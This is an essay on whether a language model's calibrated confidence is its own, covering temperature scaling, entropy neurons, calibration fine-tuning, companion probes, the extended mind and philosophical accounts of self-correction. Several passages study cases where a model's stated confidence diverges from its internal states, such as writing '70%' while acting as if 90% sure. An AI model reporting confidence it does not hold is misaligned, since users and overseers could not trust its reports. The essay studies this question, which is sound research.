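Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, of all the distributions with a given entropy, temperature scaling produces the one closest to the original, by a standard measure of difference. The analyst has therefore made the model's distribution less certain and otherwise changed it as little as possible.

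An analyst can fold a temperature fitted to token probabilities into the model's final matrix, but can't do the same with one fitted to the confidence numbers the model writes. A model that always picks its most probable token will still write "90%" after the change, because dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't alter their order.

Some models have learned their own temperature-like adjustment. Stolfo and colleagues studied "entropy neurons", which add to the internal state in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. These neurons act through a normalization step that rescales the whole state just before the final matrix. If the part of the state that affects the logits has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a part of length 4 at right angles to it, the total length becomes 5. Normalization then shrinks the first part to three-fifths of the length it would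 otherwise have. The logits shrink by the same factor, as they would at a temperature of 1.67.

To check this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activity and measured how much the model's loss changed, first letting the normalization adjust and then holding its scale constant. Holding the scale constant removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, with up to 7 billion parameters. When a text repeats itself, these neurons lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss if that prediction is wrong.

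An entropy neuron and a folded temperature are both part of the model's weights, and both scale its logits. But the model learned the neuron's effect in training, and that effect varies with the text, whereas an analyst chose the temperature, which is the same for every text. If only the neuron's adjustment seems to be the model's own, one of these differences must be the reason.

### Learning an analyst's correction

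Hager and colleagues fit a calibration map and then fine-tune the model to reproduce the map's output, which makes it harder to decide whether the confidence is the model's own. The trained model computes its confidence from the question and answer it is given, so training does more than move a constant into the model. But the researchers used the map to work out the right confidence for each training example.

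Lin and colleagues raise a related worry about GPT-3. They call a model honest if it can communicate everything it represents internally without misrepresenting any of it. A calibrated model could still lack this honesty if it imitated a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. They consider this unlikely for a model that is well calibrated on diverse questions, and GPT-3's arithmetic was too different from people's for it to copy their confidence.

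That argument rules out imitating an ordinary person, but not imitating the researchers, who took the confidence labels from a table of GPT-3's accuracy. An actor who memorized the table could give calibrated confidence in GPT-3's answers without any opinion about the arithmetic. In one version of the experiment, the labels were arbitrary names such as "john", which indicated a level of confidence only to someone with the researchers' key.

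Lin and colleagues also looked for evidence that GPT-3 already had information about whether its answers were right before it was fine-tuned. They trained a linear probe to predict whether an answer was right from embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) of the question and answer. On multiplication and division, the probe clearly beat simple cues about difficulty and came close to the fine-tuned GPT-3. On questions with several right answers, though, it did slightly worse than the cues.

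So the embeddings contained some information about correctness, and fine-tuning may have taught GPT-3 to express it. But the embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to judge whether texts are similar, not from the model that answered the questions. Keeling and Street caution more generally that a probe could predict truth from something other than beliefs. For example, it could use something like desires, if the model had them and they happened to be stronger for true statements.

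### A companion that never reports back

Ni and colleagues' companion network uses the model's internal states to estimate whether the model's answer is right, but the model never receives the estimate. The model may write "95%" when the companion's estimate is 40%, and the lower estimate won't change how the model acts. So an estimate can be based on the model's own states without being the model's credence.

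Suppose a doctor uses a brain scanner to predict how likely a patient's answers are to be right. The prediction is based on the patient's own neural activity, but it is the doctor's opinion. It might be 40% for an answer the patient is completely sure of, if her brain shows the usual signs of a mistake. The companion also learns to predict correctness, so even a perfect companion wouldn't necessarily measure how sure the model is.

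### Five criteria

These cases suggest five ways to decide whether a confidence belongs to a model:

- **Location:** the model's own weights produce the number.
- **Origin:** the model arrived at the correction itself.
- **Causal role:** the number, or the state behind it, affects what the model does.
- **Sensitivity:** the number changes appropriately when the evidence changes.
- **Fit:** the number agrees with the model's other judgments.

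The table applies them to the three cases, with an ordinary external temperature and reward-based training for comparison.

| Source of the confidence | Location | Origin | Causal role | Sensitivity | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External temperature | No | No | No | As in the original model, but scaled down | Partial |
| Folded temperature | Yes | No | No | As in the original model, but scaled down | Partial |
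| Fine-tuning on an analyst's map | Yes | No | Untested | Partial | Mixed |
| Companion network | No | Partly | No | Yes, if the model's states change | No |
| Reward for calibrated confidence | Yes | Partly | Untested | Partial | Better on familiar tasks |

The conclusions about causal role assume that the model always picks its most probable option, as Gemma did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments. Building in a temperature wouldn't change the order of the options, so it couldn't change any decision. If the model sampled from its probabilities, a higher temperature would make all its choices more random, including those that have nothing to do with confidence.

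Sensitivity can be made precise with Bayes' rule, the standard account of how credences should respond to evidence. In log-odds, the rule is a sum:

$$\text{new log-odds} = \text{old log-odds} + \ln\frac{\Pr(\text{evidence if the answer is right})}{\Pr(\text{evidence if the answer is wrong})}.$$

Evidence that is nine times as likely if the answer is right as if it is wrong should add 2.20 to the log odds, which raises a credence of 50% to 90%. At a temperature of 2.5 it adds only 0.88, which raises the credence to 71%. That is an improvement if the original model overreacted to evidence. If the model weighed evidence correctly and was only too confident to begin with, it now underreacts, because the same temperature scales both its initial confidence and its response to evidence.

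Language models' confidence responds somewhat to evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models showed high confidence when given evidence that matched the question and low confidence when given irrelevant evidence. A Bayesian would ignore irrelevant evidence, so low confidence is the right response only for a model that was already unsure. Repeating such tests before and after calibration training would show whether training improves the response to evidence or only lowers confidence overall.

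A model's confidence can come partly from the model and partly from outside. *SupportCal* (2026) fits a temperature without labels of right and wrong answers, using the probability distribution of the model's base version, from before its later training, as the target. An analyst still does the fitting, but the correction brings the model's confidence closer to what it was before that training. In reward-based training, by contrast, outsiders grade the answers and the model learns by trial and error which confidence gets the highest reward.

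The evidence so far is mixed on whether trained confidence fits with a model's other confidence judgments. RLCR made confidences in rival answers roughly consistent on familiar questions, but less so on new ones. Training models to state a numerical confidence did little to improve the comparisons that Steyvers and colleagues tested.

### People learn from outside feedback too

Confidence can be the model's own even if the model had help correcting it. Kadane and Fischhoff recommend prompt, clear feedback as the way to improve people's probability judgments. A weather forecaster might learn, for example, that it rained on only 70% of the days for which she had said 90%. After a season of such feedback, she is 70% sure of rain when she sees the same kind of sky. That 70% is now her own belief, although the records came from outside and a supervisor may have calculated the percentages. Rochford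 (2013), in *Agent and Environment*, goes further and proposes calibration as a general account of how agents learn.

The comparison applies to a trained model only if the training has worked in the same way. Suppose a second forecaster keeps judging the sky as she always has, but memorizes the supervisor's table and writes "70%" whenever she feels 90% sure of rain. Her reports are as well calibrated as her colleague's, but the two would act differently. She would pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, while her colleague would pay at most 70 cents. Dry days would also surprise her more often than her reports suggest.

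Both forecasters got their correction from the same supervisor, so its origin can't explain why only one of them believes it. They differ in whether they rely on the 70% when making choices and forming expectations. A model could be like either forecaster, whether it was fine-tuned on an analyst's map or trained with rewards.

How a model was trained may still be evidence of whether its confidence is its own. A model trained on supplied confidence numbers can succeed by memorizing which number goes with which kind of question, as the second forecaster did with her table. If the model receives only right-or-wrong grades, it has to find the numbers itself, and it can do so by drawing on its own uncertainty. But it could also rely on learned cues about difficulty, so the kind of training alone doesn't show what the model learned.

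### A belief outside the head

Philosophers who defend the extended mind thesis argue that a belief can even be outside the believer. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. On these philosophers' view, Otto believed the museum was at that address before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it, because the notebook entry does for him what memory does for her.

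Otto's notebook entries count as beliefs only because he consults them whenever they are relevant, can get at them easily, and trusts them without further thought. An external map could meet similar conditions. A system could pass each of the model's confidences through the map, return the corrected number to the model, and let the model use it to decide whether to answer, search or ask for help. If the model always relied on the corrected number, that number would have the causal role of a belief even though the map was outside the weights.

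The belief would then belong to the whole system of model and map, much as Otto's belongs to Otto and his notebook. A map that only changes the number on a user's screen would not qualify, and neither would the companion network as Ni and colleagues used it. One might also object to including the map at all, because Otto accepted each fact before writing it down, whereas the model never accepted the analyst's curve. But defenders of the thesis are unsure whether past acceptance is necessary, since people may acquire beliefs without noticing.

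Few people accept every consequence of this view, and one can reject it by requiring beliefs to be internal. But anyone who does so needs to explain why location matters when everything else is the same. The difference in location can be very small, since a temperature produces the same confidence whether it is applied to the model's logits afterward or folded into its weights.

### Correcting oneself and being corrected

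An analyst who lowers a model's 90% confidence to 70% is treating the model as an instrument. White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, describes treating other people this way, using their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. He asks whether people should also treat themselves as a third party would.

Roush (2009), in *Second Guessing*, answers with a rule that applies to oneself and others alike. Suppose a witness is 95% sure that John is the murderer, and then learns from psychologists that confident eyewitnesses are often wrong. Let *P* be the witness's credences and PR the objective probability. The rule is

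$$P\bigl(q \mid P(q) = n \text{ and } \mathrm{PR}(q \mid P(q) = n) = z\bigr) = z.$$

People who believe a claim to degree *n*, and learn that claims like it are true with probability *z* when they believe them to that degree, should change their credence to *z*. Roush derives this rule from the widely accepted principle that people's credences should match what they take the objective probabilities to be. The rule doesn't conflict with Dawid's theorem about forecasters who can't coherently correct themselves, because Dawid's forecaster has already taken the whole record into account, while the witness has just learned something new.

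The calculation is the same for someone else's beliefs. If Alice is 90% sure of something, and she is right half the time when she is that sure, a listener with no other relevant information should be 50% sure. The listener's 50% doesn't have to cohere with Alice's 90%, just as an analyst's 70% doesn't have to cohere with the model's 90%. But people who correct themselves can't keep the old credence alongside the new one. As Roush puts it, "all judgments that could affect my beliefs must be made by me".

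By this standard, an external map is clearly correction by someone else. Calibration training doesn't quite fit the description of either correction by someone else or self-correction. It changes the weights until the model gives a different confidence, without the model having to consider its own reliability. It would be more like self-correction in Roush's sense if a model read its own track record in the prompt, concluded that it is usually too confident, and revised both its number and its decisions. Lin and colleagues came fairly close when they put 50 labeled examples in GPT-3's prompt, but the labels already gave the confidence levels, so the model didn't have to draw the conclusion itself.

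A track record is a limited guide even for judging one's own conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses a principle drawn from White's paper, that a person's confidence in a conclusion should equal how reliable they would have expected to be beforehand. Suppose Anton and Ana reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton has reasoned correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under the principle, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, so Anton gets no credit for reasoning well. An external recalibration map likewise assigns the same confidence to well-reasoned and badly reasoned answers with the same raw score.

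Sliwa and Horowitz (2015), in *Respecting All The Evidence*, propose assigning the 60% to whichever conclusion the evidence actually supports. Ana should then be 60% confident in Anton's conclusion, but she can't follow this advice because she doesn't know she has misread the evidence. Roush's rule avoids this problem by starting from the confidence that a person's own reasoning produced and using it to determine which part of their track record applies.

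Roush also considers whether such corrections could go on forever, since the corrected credence has a reliability of its own. She answers that each further correction requires new evidence. The record that led from 90% to 70% concerns answers given at 90%, so it doesn't show how reliable the corrected 70% is. In practice, too, the same correction should be made only once, whoever it belongs to. If developers train a model to write "70%" where it used to write "90%", and an analyst keeps applying the old Platt map from the running example, the 70% becomes 63%.

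### Is there a credence to own?

All of this assumes that a model can have credences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if the right kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have them. If they are right, a model's "70%" isn't a report of anything, and training can't change that.

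Others are skeptical for different reasons. *Talking about Large Language Models* warns against applying the intuitions people use with one another to language models, because the models work so differently. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), who promote an alternative kind of model, argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that language models learn how people express confidence and not how often the models themselves are right, so calibration has to come from outside. This fairly describes what pretraining teaches about stated confidence, but training a model on its own record of right and wrong answers supplies the missing information.

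A model's confidence can be calibrated even if its words are meaningless, just as the height of a mercury column can accurately indicate the temperature without meaning anything. But if the words are meaningless, we would have to give up the aim of making models honest about how sure they are. The argument from meaning also doesn't settle whether models have belief-like internal states, since an animal can expect food without being able to say so.

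Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test for beliefs without relying on what the words mean. They infer a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and check whether it predicts how the model will respond to new prompts. They conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, and that these predictions generally work better for more capable models.

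Researchers could run the same test on a model before and after calibration training. If the model states 70% but bets as if it were 90% sure, no single degree of belief will predict both the stated confidence and the bets. If one number near 70% predicts its reports, its bets and its answers to related questions, the case for calling that number its credence is much stronger.

A confidence number that predicts a model's behavior would still not meet Keeling and Street's standard, because it might only be an observer's summary of that behavior. The standard also requires evidence of an internal state behind the number, which steering experiments could provide.
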